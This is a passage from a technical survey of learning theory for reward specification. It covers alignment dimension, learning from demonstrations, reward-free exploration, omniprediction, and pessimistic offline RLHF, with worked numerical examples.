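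This still works if every prompt has its own limit, as in Hanneke, Wang and Xu's version. The VC dimension is then infinite if there are infinitely many prompts, and data about other prompts would not reveal the limit for a new one. They use the example to show what can go wrong when a learner fits a yes-or-no reward model and then picks an answer that the model accepts. Suppose the limit for a new prompt is equally likely to be any number of words from 1 to 1,000, and the reference policy writes answers either exactly at the limit or one word over. The model helps only where its output changes from yes to no as length increases. Between any two such changes there must be a change from no to yes, where the learner picks the wrong answer. With ties broken at random, the learner therefore succeeds at most 50.05% of the time. Choosing the answer with the higher score, where the score is minus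 the number of words, would succeed every time, even though that score is a terrible estimate of the reward. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave open how far real-valued scores can help in general.

Now suppose that the true rule might instead accept every answer above some minimum length. Either answer in a triple could now be the winner, so the dimension is at least 1. It is no more than 1, because no single rule makes the shorter answer win in one triple and the longer answer win in another. The learner only has to find out whether to pick the shortest or the longest answer, and one training pool with both acceptable and unacceptable answers is enough to show which.

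With pools of 53 answers, at most 0.5% of pools contain no acceptable answer, which leaves an allowance of 0.5% for errors from picking from the wrong end. If fewer than 0.5% of pools are mixed, the error from a wrong guess stays within this allowance, because the learner's choice makes no difference in the other pools. If mixed pools are more common, the chance of seeing none in 600 training pools is below 5%. So 600 labelled pools suffice for δ = 0.05.

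If the preferred end could vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, the class could shatter one triple per prompt. With infinitely many prompts, its dimension would be infinite, and no finite number of labelled pools would be enough.

### When no candidate is safe

Picking the shortest answer is a form of pessimism. The learner considers every rule that both fits the training data and accepts at least one answer in the current pool, then selects an answer that all these rules accept. This works whenever such an answer exists, but one may not exist even when the class has dimension 1.

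Hanneke, Wang and Xu give an example with two possible answers, A and B. Answer A is acceptable for every prompt except possibly one, where B is sure to be acceptable instead. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception. At any new prompt, A is unacceptable under some rule consistent with the training data, and B is unacceptable under another, so a pessimistic learner has no safe choice. A less cautious learner can pick A unless the training data have shown that this prompt is the exception. It will rarely be wrong, since an exception common enough to matter would probably have appeared in training.

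### A comparator and a tournament

To prove that a finite dimension is enough, Hanneke, Wang and Xu have the learner train a comparator instead of estimating the reward. The comparator takes a prompt and two answers and returns the better one. The learner draws one random pair of answers from each training pool, keeps the pair if exactly one answer is acceptable, and trains the comparator on the pairs it kept. This is a yes-or-no prediction problem, except that it has no right answer when both answers are acceptable or neither is. The problem's VC dimension, counting only the pairs with a right answer, is exactly the alignment dimension. Noga Alon and colleagues showed in 2021 how to learn such partly defined functions, and Hanneke, Wang and Xu use their method.

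At test time, the learner compares every pair in the new pool, gives the winner of each comparison a point, and selects an answer with the most points. Suppose a pool has two acceptable answers and three unacceptable ones, and the comparator is right about every pair that contains one of each. Each acceptable answer beats all three unacceptable ones and gets at least 3 points. Each unacceptable answer can beat only the other two unacceptable ones and gets at most 2, so the learner selects an acceptable answer. The same argument works for any pool with at least one acceptable answer. Comparisons within either group can come out any way, even in a cycle, so the comparator need not agree with any single reward function.

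The method demands a very accurate comparator. A pool of 53 contains 1,378 pairs, and the proof requires the comparator to be right about all the mixed ones at once. To keep the chance of any mistake below 0.5%, it allows an error on only about one pair in 276,000. The number of training pools that the theorem calls for is

m = C (k²/ε) [D ln²(Dk/ε) + ln(1/δ)],

where D is the alignment dimension (or 1, if that is larger) and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. For the example with short or long answers, this comes to about 21 million times C, against the 600 found directly. The theorem settles which classes are learnable, but it is a poor guide to how much data a given class needs, and Hanneke, Wang and Xu list the best possible sample size as an open problem.

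For the other half of the theorem, suppose the dimension is infinite and take any m and k. The class then shatters some set of more than 4mk² triples. Let the reference policy sample answers uniformly from these triples, and let a coin toss determine which answer in each triple is acceptable. The training data include answers from at most mk triples. At least three quarters of test pools therefore consist entirely of answers from triples the learner has never seen, and in those pools it does no better than chance. Its average error is at least 3/8, even though half of all candidates are acceptable, every label is correct and the true rule is in the class.

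### Learning from correct answers alone

Labelled pools are expensive, and developers often have only one good answer to each training question. This is usual in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate such answers. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only these demonstrations and then has to write an answer itself. The paper assumes that the true reward belongs to a finite class R, but makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

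The standard training method, maximum likelihood, can fail badly under these assumptions. Suppose there is one question and two possible rules for which answers are correct. Rule A accepts 100 answers, rule B accepts 101, and they have only one answer in common. Rule B is true, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. If the learner assumes that demonstrators pick uniformly at random from the correct answers, each demonstration has probability 1/100 under A and 1/101 under B. Maximum likelihood therefore selects A, however many demonstrations there are. An answer drawn uniformly at random from those A accepts is correct 1% of the time, while repeating the demonstrated answer would always be correct.

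Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weight for every rule, starting at 1. For each training question, the learner first gives the answer for which the rules that accept it have the largest total weight. It then sees the demonstrated answer and makes two changes:

- It drops every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer.
- It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

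The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were correct. Its answer always has at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so each update removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises above |R|. The true rule is never dropped, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes that weight is at least 2^M, so 2^M is at most |R|, which gives the bound. With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes over any number of questions. Without the doubling, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to |R|.

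To answer new questions, the learner picks a random point in its training run and answers as it would have at that point. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m.

For 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, about 15,500 demonstrations guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. The bound is uniform in the stronger sense because it holds simultaneously for all rules that fit the demonstrations, so the learner doesn't need to work out which of them is true.

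The obstacle is computation. If the reward class is a neural network with N parameters of 32 bits each, ln|R| is manageable because it grows roughly in proportion to N, but the algorithm would have to store up to 2^(32N) weights. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, propose a practical substitute. They keep maximum likelihood but penalize entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, to discourage the model from putting probability on answers that nobody demonstrated. They found that this improved accuracy on mathematics and coding tasks. Their proof requires a stronger assumption than Joshi and colleagues make, namely that the demonstrator's own policy is in the learner's class.

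Infinite classes can be harder to learn from demonstrations. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, describe a class with three possible answers and two cases. In the first case, answer 1 is correct for every prompt, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the prompt. In the second, 2 and 3 are correct for every prompt and 1 never is. The learner could tell which case holds from one prompt with all its correct answers marked, and could then always answer 1 or always answer 2. But it can't tell the cases apart if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, so the class is not learnable from demonstrations. The class also has infinite alignment dimension, because a pool might contain only answers 2 and 3, which makes choosing from a pool harder here than writing an answer.

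### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees need a class that contains the true reward and a source of good answers. Hanneke, Wang and Xu use the reference policy, whose success rate is at least γ. Joshi and colleagues have no reference policy and use the demonstrator instead.

The γ condition must hold for practically every prompt, which is a stronger requirement than holding on average. In an experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered 512 grade-school mathematics questions 32 times each and was right 20.9% of the time. If it had a 20.9% chance of being right on every question, 99.9% of the pools of 32 answers would have contained a correct one. Only 77% did, because some questions were far harder for the model than others.

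In the same experiment, selecting with a perfect checker gave a correct answer for 77% of the questions, the most any selection method could achieve. This share fell to 53% when the experimenters flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, and to 29% when they flipped 30%. On a hard question with 2 correct answers among 32, a checker with a 10% error rate will on average approve 3 wrong answers and about 2 right ones. Hanneke, Wang and Xu's learner uses labels only in training, where it could in principle average out random errors, but their proof assumes that every label is correct.

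Joshi and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators. The learner aims to nearly match the demonstrator, and the regret bound gains a term that shrinks only as 1/√m. If the demonstrator falls 0.1 short of the optimum, the number of demonstrations needed to come within 0.01 of the demonstrator's value rises from about 15,500 to 1.9 million.

Neither paper offers an agnostic version, and the tournament argument would not extend to one easily. The proof adds up errors over 1,378 pairs, so if approximation error left even the best comparator wrong on one pair in 1,000, the bound would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

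Agnostic results do exist for learners that write their own answers. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) bounds the regret when questions arrive one at a time. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues study learning from a fixed sample, with a limit on how many answers can be correct for each prompt. In this setting, every class that is learnable in the realizable case is also learnable in the agnostic case if the training data show all the correct answers, but this fails if the data show only one correct answer per prompt.

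Their counterexample has one prompt, three possible answers and three rules, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. Suppose that two thirds of users would accept either answer 1 or answer 2, and the other third would accept only answer 3. The best rule, which accepts 1 and 2, is wrong about a third of the users, so an agnostic learner has to get its error close to 1/3. Answering 1 or 2 would achieve this, but answer 3 would fail two thirds of the time. If the larger group demonstrates 1 and 2 equally often, each answer makes up a third of the demonstrations, and the data would look the same if the smaller group accepted only 1 or only 2 instead. Any learner must give some answer at least a third of the time, and if that is the answer the smaller group accepts, the learner's error is at least 1/9 above the best rule's. More demonstrations would not help, but asking a few dozen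 users to mark every answer they accept would almost certainly reveal which answer the smaller group accepts.

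## Gathering data before the reward is known

So far the reward was fixed when the learner gathered its data, even if the learner knew little about it. Sometimes the reward is chosen only after the data is gathered. A team may explore what a warehouse robot can do before deciding which jobs to give it, or a hospital may train a risk predictor for doctors whose decisions have different consequences. The learner then needs data good enough for any reward someone might choose.

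### Exploring without a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At first, the agent doesn't know the probability that an action in one state will lead to another. It runs some episodes and records its states and actions, but receives no reward. Then someone specifies a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at every step, and the agent must plan a policy from the record alone. With high probability, the record must let the agent plan a near-optimal policy for any reward function, even one that an adversary designs after the exploration. This is useful in practice because designers often adjust a reward many times before a system behaves as they want, and a standard algorithm would need new data after every change.

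One record can serve all rewards because the reward has no effect on how the environment behaves. The value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P_π(s, a, h) · r(s, a, h),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps, and P_π(s, a, h) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a. Only r depends on the task. Jin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the agent's estimate of V(π) is within ε of the truth for every policy and every reward simultaneously.

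As with uniform convergence in agnostic learning, the agent can then safely pick the policy that looks best in the estimated model. Any policy within ε of the best one in that model has true regret of at most 3ε.

Acting at random would not produce such data. In a corridor of 20 steps, where one of two actions leads forward at each step and the other leads back to the start, random actions reach the end in 20 steps about once in a million episodes, although the best policy gets there every time. Jin and colleagues solve this by defining an artificial reward for each state and step, which is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. The agent uses a standard algorithm to learn policies that get there, then gathers its data by running policies chosen at random from this collection. For every state that is not too hard to reach, the data contain each action there at least 1/(2SAH)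 times as often as data from any other policy would.

The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²). With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that threshold is 5 in a million. There are 1,000 combinations of state and step, and reaching an ignored one loses at most 10 points of reward, so ignoring them all lowers the expected reward by at most 1,000 × 0.000005 × 10 = 0.05.

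### The price of being ready for every reward

Not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S. For example, a single action might lead to any of 100 next states. If the agent knows each state's value on a scale from 0 to 1, it only has to estimate the average value. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 tries are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

If the agent doesn't know the reward, someone may later choose one that pays 1 in exactly the states that came up too often in the sample and 0 in the others. With 100 equally likely states and 738 tries, the agent would overestimate the action's value under that reward by about 0.15. There are 2^100 rewards that pay 0 or 1 in each state, and adding up the failure probabilities over all of them raises the number of tries needed to about 14,600. This number grows in proportion to S because the logarithm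 of 2^S does. The agent needs such estimates for actions in all S states, which gives the other factor of S.

Jin and colleagues show that, up to constants and logarithms, H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough for small ε and at least H²S²A/ε² are necessary. Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that H³S²A/ε² episodes are necessary if the transition probabilities can change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already achieved this bound, so the correct exponent of H in this case is 3. For a single known reward, the number is H³SA/ε², according to Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

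The table compares these figures for 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. It also includes Ridel and Cohen's bound for a reward from a fairly small class fixed in advance.

| What the agent must be ready for | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | 40 million | 400 billion |
| A small class of rewards | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | 4.04 billion | 800 billion |
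| Any reward | H³S²A/ε² | 4 billion | 40 trillion |

Only the ratios mean much here, because the constants are missing. Preparing for any reward takes 100 times as much data as learning for one, so it saves data for a designer who expects to try more than about 100 rewards. Naming a small class of rewards in advance saves data only at high accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the term H⁴S²A/ε cancels the saving completely. Ridel and Cohen had already reduced that term from H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε in earlier work.

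The extra factor of S also depends on treating every state as unrelated to the others. *Linear* decision processes describe transitions and rewards through a list of known features, and *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds no comparable extra factor in that setting.

### Exploring first and asking people later

Often nobody can write the later reward down, but people can compare examples of behaviour. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for this case that keeps people out of the exploration. They assume that the total reward of an episode is a weighted sum of known features, d of them per step, with unknown weights. For a delivery robot, the features might be travel time and spilled goods. The method has four stages:

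1. The agent explores without a reward and learns a model of the environment.
2. It uses the model to choose pairs of policies, and runs each pair to get two recorded episodes.
3. People say which episode in each pair they prefer, and the algorithm fits the weights to their answers with the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The agent plans a policy that does best under the fitted weights.

The choice of pairs matters because comparing two episodes gives no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in both. If the earlier pairs differed mainly in travel time, the algorithm looks for two policies that its model predicts will differ a lot in spills. It therefore needs enough comparisons to cover the features, regardless of how many states the robot can be in.

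Zhan and colleagues compare their method with one from 2021 that asks people for feedback throughout exploration. Ignoring the horizon and some constants, both methods need about (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of episodes, where κ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. The older method needs a human comparison for every pair, while theirs needs only κ²d²/ε² comparisons. With S = 100 states, A = 4 actions, d = 5 features and a maximum total reward of 1, S²Ad is 200,000 and κ²d² is about 650, so their method needs about 300 times fewer comparisons. Doubling the number of states would quadruple S²Ad without changing κ²d².

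People can also do all their comparisons in one batch, without waiting for the agent to collect new episodes. Another group with different priorities can judge the same episodes, as long as their reward uses the same features.

The weak point is κ, which grows exponentially with the largest total reward an episode can have. Raising that maximum from 1 to 5 raises κ from about 5 to about 150, and the number of comparisons for the same ε almost 900-fold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better episode 99.3% of the time when the difference in total reward is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so telling these differences apart takes many comparisons.

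Zhan and colleagues therefore also analyse comparisons between two actions in the same state. The exponential growth then depends on how much a single action can change the best achievable total reward, which is small if the agent can recover from most mistakes. But people have to judge each action by what would follow if the agent acted optimally from then on, which is harder than comparing two finished episodes.

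### One forecast for many decisions

The problem is much easier when the learner's actions don't influence what happens. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) consider a predictor of whether a patient has an infectious disease. The patient may want to go for a walk or to work in a nursing home, and a wrong decision does much more harm in the nursing home.

Suppose the predicted probability of infection is 20%, and the costs are as follows:

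| Decision | Cost of missing an infection | Cost of needless isolation | Expected cost of letting the patient go | Expected cost of isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Nursing home | 20 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The patient can take a walk but should stay away from the nursing home. Isolation is better if the probability of infection exceeds c₀/(c₀ + c₁), where c₀ is the loss from needless isolation and c₁ the loss from a missed infection. This threshold is 33% for the walk and 4.8% for the nursing home. A classifier trained only for the walk would output "go" both for patients with a 20% risk and for those with a 2% risk, so its output would not show which of them should stay away from the nursing home.

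The same step works for any loss function ℓ, which gives the cost of each action under each outcome and so acts as a negative reward. Given a forecast p that the outcome is 1, the user picks the action t with the lowest value of

p · ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) · ℓ(0, t).

Acting on the true probabilities would be optimal for every loss. A learner can rarely get those, so Gopalan and colleagues set a weaker requirement. They fix a class of decision rules and a family of losses. A predictor is an omnipredictor if, for every loss in the family, acting on its forecasts gives an average loss at most ε above that of the best rule in the class for that loss. This guarantee is agnostic because no rule in the class has to be right, and uniform over specifications because one predictor has to work for all the losses.

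### Why the forecasts need not be true

In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) retell a short proof that such predictors work. The proof uses a simulated world in which the forecasts are true by construction. If the predictor gives a patient a 20% risk, a random draw makes that patient infected 20% of the time. In this world, no rule has a lower average loss than acting on the forecasts. If the average loss of each rule in the class differs by at most ε between the simulated world and the real one, and the same holds for acting on the forecasts, then acting on the forecasts is at most 2ε worse in the real world than the best rule in the class.

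These conditions rule out some calibrated predictors. Suppose half of all patients have a symptom and a 40% risk of infection, and the other half have no risk. A predictor that gives everyone a 20% risk is calibrated, because 20% of the patients with that forecast are infected. With the costs for a walk, the best decision given this forecast is to let everyone go, at an average cost of 0.4. Isolating only the patients with the symptom costs 0.3. In the simulated world, where everyone has a 20% risk, the same rule would cost 0.6. By comparing 0.3 with 0.6, a learner can detect that its forecasts are wrong for patients with the symptom and correct them.

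These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor can be wrong even about the overall rate of the outcome. Suppose that half of all cases are positive, in a pattern that no rule in the class can detect. Forecasting 50% for every case is then an omnipredictor for a broad family of losses. Raising the forecast to 100% for exactly the positive cases can only improve decisions about those cases and leaves the others unchanged, so the new predictor is still an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 75%, while the true rate is 50%. Like the seller's straight line, it supports good decisions without describing the world correctly. Reading the forecasts as frequencies requires a separate calibration guarantee, which most existing methods happen to provide.

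### How much data an omnipredictor needs

Earlier methods needed on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ samples. Okoroafor and colleagues reduce this to about 1/ε², the same rate as for a single loss, and conclude that there is "essentially no cost" to omniprediction for a very broad family of losses. Their predictor is randomized, so two identical patients could receive different forecasts. Noarov and Roth (2026) achieve the same rate with a deterministic predictor in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*.

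Reward-free exploration increases the number of samples needed by a factor of S, but omniprediction needs almost no extra samples because the outcome here is a single yes or no. Whatever the loss, the best action for a patient depends on one unknown number. Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores*, study predictors that compete with linear rules. For yes-or-no outcomes, a forecast based on one weighted sum of the features is enough for a family of losses. With K possible outcomes, the predictor may need K − 1 such sums. Their sample bound stays near 1/ε² for two or three outcomes but grows as 1/ε^(K−1) for four or more. At ε = 0.1, this factor is 100 for three outcomes and 100,000 for six. Nobody knows whether this growth is unavoidable in general, though they avoid it for some special sets of features.

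Numerical outcomes raise the same difficulty. Gopalan and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 with probability 40% and otherwise spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. The mean, 0.54, minimizes expected squared error, while the median, about 0.83, minimizes expected absolute error. Neither number can be calculated from the other. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) therefore has the predictor supply several statistics, enough to approximate every loss in the family.

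The family of losses can also be too large if the cases don't come from a fixed distribution. In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) study forecasts made one at a time against an adversary. They consider all bounded proper losses, for which reporting the true probability is the best policy. These include losses where the right decision flips at an arbitrary threshold, as in the isolation example. For any forecaster, an adversary can choose a sequence of cases and one of these losses so that after T rounds the expected total loss is at least T/12 above that of the better of two simple benchmark rules. The average excess per round therefore doesn't shrink to zero as T grows. If the family is restricted to mixable losses, which include squared error and logarithmic loss, the total excess grows only as T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

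Users may differ in which people they care about as well as in their loss functions. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care doctor and an actuary who use the same risk predictor for different groups of patients. The paper's predictor performs nearly as well as the best rule for every loss and every group in classes fixed beforehand. The permitted error is ε divided by the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is ten times larger for a group that makes up 1% of patients than for the population as a whole.

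### Rewards that the data cannot serve

All these methods require the later reward to depend only on what the learner has recorded. Suppose a delivery robot logs its position and travel time but not its noise, and the owner later asks for quiet deliveries. More episodes with the same log would not reveal which of two equally fast routes is quieter. Similarly, a predictor of hospital readmission cannot help a doctor whose main concern is pain. Balakrishnan and colleagues build this restriction into their definition, where a loss can depend only on the prediction and the recorded outcome.

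The reward must also be stated correctly, or people's answers must be enough to recover it. If the robot's owner asks for speed and forgets to mention spills, reward-free exploration produces a policy that is nearly optimal for speed, however much it spills. Asking people to compare deliveries could reveal that they dislike spills, but only if spills are among the features and the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose.

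Omniprediction also treats the outcome as independent of the action. A forecast of infection can guide the decision to isolate a patient, because isolation doesn't change whether the patient is already infected. But suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 5% in some patients and does nothing for others. The forecast without the drug is 20% for both groups, so the doctor can't use it to decide whom to treat, whatever costs are assigned to each error. The hospital also needs records of what happened to similar patients who took the drug. An agent that explores can collect such records by trying each action, but a learner with a fixed dataset, as Steier points out, is limited to what the data cover.

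## Fixed comparison data and a reward class that does not contain the truth

Developers often train a reward model on data collected earlier, so they can't experiment near the current choice, as the seller did, or explore until they have enough data for any reward. They have only the responses that the reference policy produced and people's judgements of them. If the reward class also leaves out the true reward, the best a learner can do is find the member of the class that fits these judgements most closely, and the response that member scores highest may be terrible.

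### A good fit and the worst response

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and the reference policy gives each equally often. The true reward is 0.5 for 999 of them and 0 for the other one. A reward model scores the 999 correctly but gives the bad response a score of 1. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.001. The policy that maximizes the model's score always gives the bad response, so its regret is 0.5, the largest possible in this example.

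The problem would be hard to detect from comparisons. If people compare random pairs of responses, only 0.2% of the pairs include the bad one. For those pairs, the model predicts that people prefer the bad response 62% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards gives 38%. The model's predictions for all other pairs are exactly right, so only about two in 1,000 new comparisons could expose the error.

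An agnostic guarantee on prediction doesn't help either, because a learner that satisfies it may return such a model instead of a less accurate one that leads to better choices, as with models f and g earlier. No level of error is low enough to be safe. With 10,000 responses instead of 1,000, the model's error falls to 0.0001, but its regret is still 0.5.

### Why coverage multiplies the error

The mean squared error (MSE) is an average over the reference policy's responses, but a new policy gives responses different probabilities. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any response. Switching policies therefore multiplies each response's weight in the average by at most C, so the mean squared error under the new policy is at most C · MSE. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so for any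 new policy, the fitted reward is within √(C · MSE) of the true value on average.

The greedy policy has the highest fitted reward of all policies. It can be worse than the best policy only if the model underestimates the best policy, overestimates the greedy one, or both. Each of these errors is at most √(C · MSE), which gives

regret ≤ 2√(C · MSE),

where C has to be large enough for both policies.

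In the example, C is 1,000 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But regret can reach 1 even when the MSE is small. Suppose one response is worth 1, another is worth 0 and the rest are worth 0.5, and the model scores the best one 0.49, the worst one 0.51 and the rest correctly. The MSE is about 0.0005 and the bound is 1.44, while the regret is 1 because the model scores the worst response highest.

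To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the model needs an MSE of 0.00025 if C is 10 and 0.0000025 if C is 1,000. For language models, C can be far larger. If the reference policy gives each of the 50 words in a response a probability of one half, a policy that always writes that response has a C of about 10¹⁵. The penalty in RLHF limits C, because with fitted rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/τ) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. That limit is about 7 for τ = 0.5 and 22,000 for τ = 0.1. But a policy that stays this close to the reference policy can't improve on it much.

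The same mismatch misled the seller who fitted a line to old sales at low prices and then charged a high price. That seller could find a better price by running a few experiments, but a learner with fixed data cannot collect more, so it has to account for the mismatch when it chooses a policy.

### Discounting what the data barely cover

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a lower bound on its reward instead of by the estimate itself. Lee and colleagues analyse a version for policies that give one response to each prompt. For such a policy, they define C(π) as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of the chosen response. The learner picks the policy that maximizes

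E[f(x, π(x))] − γ√(C(π) − 1),

where f is the fitted reward and γ² is an upper bound on its MSE after subtracting each prompt's average error.

The three responses from the first section of this reference, with model f, show the effect. The value of γ is 0.032.

| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
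| B | 49.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The greedy policy gives response C, and the pessimistic one gives response A, which is the best.

The penalty is at least as large as any possible overestimate, so the chosen policy's true value is at least its lower bound. That lower bound is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound, which is at most 2γ√(C* − 1) below the best policy's true value, where C* is the best policy's coverage coefficient. The regret is therefore at most 2γ√(C* − 1), or 0.06 in the example. Lee and colleagues' bound for the greedy policy has the same form, but C must cover every response that some function in the class would rank first, so the bound is about 2.

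But the learner has to know γ. If it set γ to a fifth of the true value in this example, it would choose response C again. Lee and colleagues point out that when the class leaves out the true reward, γ has to include the approximation error, which the learner usually doesn't know. A worst-case value can be large enough to make the bound useless.

Pessimism over single responses also fails in the example with 1,000 responses, because they all have the same penalty and the bad one still ranks first. The learner needs to be able to randomize. For a randomized policy, C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero for the reference policy itself. Moving one percentage point of probability to the bad response raises the fitted reward by 0.005 but the penalty by 0.01, so the pessimistic learner keeps the reference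 policy, with a regret of 0.0005.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a chi-squared penalty when selecting among a model's sampled responses. It also proves that the reference policy's coverage of good responses and the reward model's MSE together limit the reward any selection method can achieve, regardless of computation. The KL penalty in RLHF penalizes large changes from the reference policy less strongly. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among 1,000 responses and the new policy always gives the same one of them, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

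### Where maximum likelihood fails

The choice between the two rules matters even when the class contains the true reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, assuming that the true weights are in the class and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. These rewards resemble the last layer of a reward model, which computes a weighted sum of features from a language model (4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues).

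Their example of failure has four responses to one prompt. The first feature lowers the reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons in the data, all but one are between responses 1 and 2, and the last is between 2 and 3. In that last comparison, the person picks response 2 with probability 27%, although it is worse. If they do, the maximum likelihood estimate treats the first feature as good, because no other comparison gives evidence about that feature. The greedy policy then gives response 1 or 2 and has a regret of at least 1. More comparisons between 1 and 2 would not change this, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

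The pessimistic learner scores each response by its lowest reward under any weights that fit the data reasonably well. Since comparisons don't determine the overall level of reward, it measures every response against a baseline. Take response 3 as the baseline. Responses 1 and 2 differ from it in the first feature, about which the data provide very little information, so their lower bounds are very low. Response 4 differs from it only in the second feature. The comparisons between responses 1 and 2 measure exactly this feature, so the learner can identify response 4 as the best even though it never appears in the data.

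Coverage of features can therefore be good where coverage of individual responses is nonexistent. Zhu and colleagues' general bound on regret is proportional to

√((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features, multiplied by a measure of how well the compared pairs cover the difference between the best response and the baseline. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor when this coverage is good.

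The choice of baseline matters a great deal. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. In their example, these belong to response 2, which appears in every comparison. Relative to response 2, response 1 is a small, well-supported improvement, while responses 3 and 4 are risky. The pessimistic learner would then pick response 1 or 2 and incur a loss of at least 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the coverage of response 4 relative to response 2 is so poor that the bound gives no useful guarantee. A single comparison isn't enough to tell whether the first feature is good or bad, but maximum likelihood relies on it anyway. The pessimistic learner stays with the baseline, so its performance depends on how good the baseline is.

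For neural networks, the pessimistic choice is usually too hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues see the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute. Their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it.

### Errors that cancel within a prompt

A reward class that does not contain the true reward can still lead to the right choice. The assistant that buys train tickets for a client who uses a wheelchair knows only about speed and price. If every train on a route is equally hard to board, the missing feature lowers the value of every ticket by the same amount, and the assistant still picks the right one. But the missing feature can change which ticket is best if only some trains have step-free access.

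Lee and colleagues build their analysis on this distinction. Their assumption of weak realizability is that

r(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b(x),

where f* belongs to the class and b(x) can be any function of the prompt alone. The true reward itself may lie far outside the class. One source of such a term could be people who give generous scores to poems and harsh ones to proofs.

The data consist of n prompts with k numerical scores each, so the learner can use the scores directly or turn them into comparisons. Value regression fits the scores by minimizing the squared error of f(x, a). Value-difference regression fits the differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt by minimizing the squared error of f(x, a) − f(x, a′). The term b(x) cancels in every difference.

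For a finite class of M functions, Lee and colleagues bound the MSE of each method, after subtracting each prompt's average, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Fitting scores: 2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/n + 18σ²/(nk)] · ln(M/δ)
- Fitting differences: (8/3) · [7F²/n + (12σ² + 8FR)/(nk)] · ln(2M/δ)

Here ε is the approximation error, the MSE of the best function in the class. F is the largest score any function in the class gives, R is the largest possible reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. Terms divided by n shrink only with more prompts, because extra responses to old prompts give little information about new prompts.

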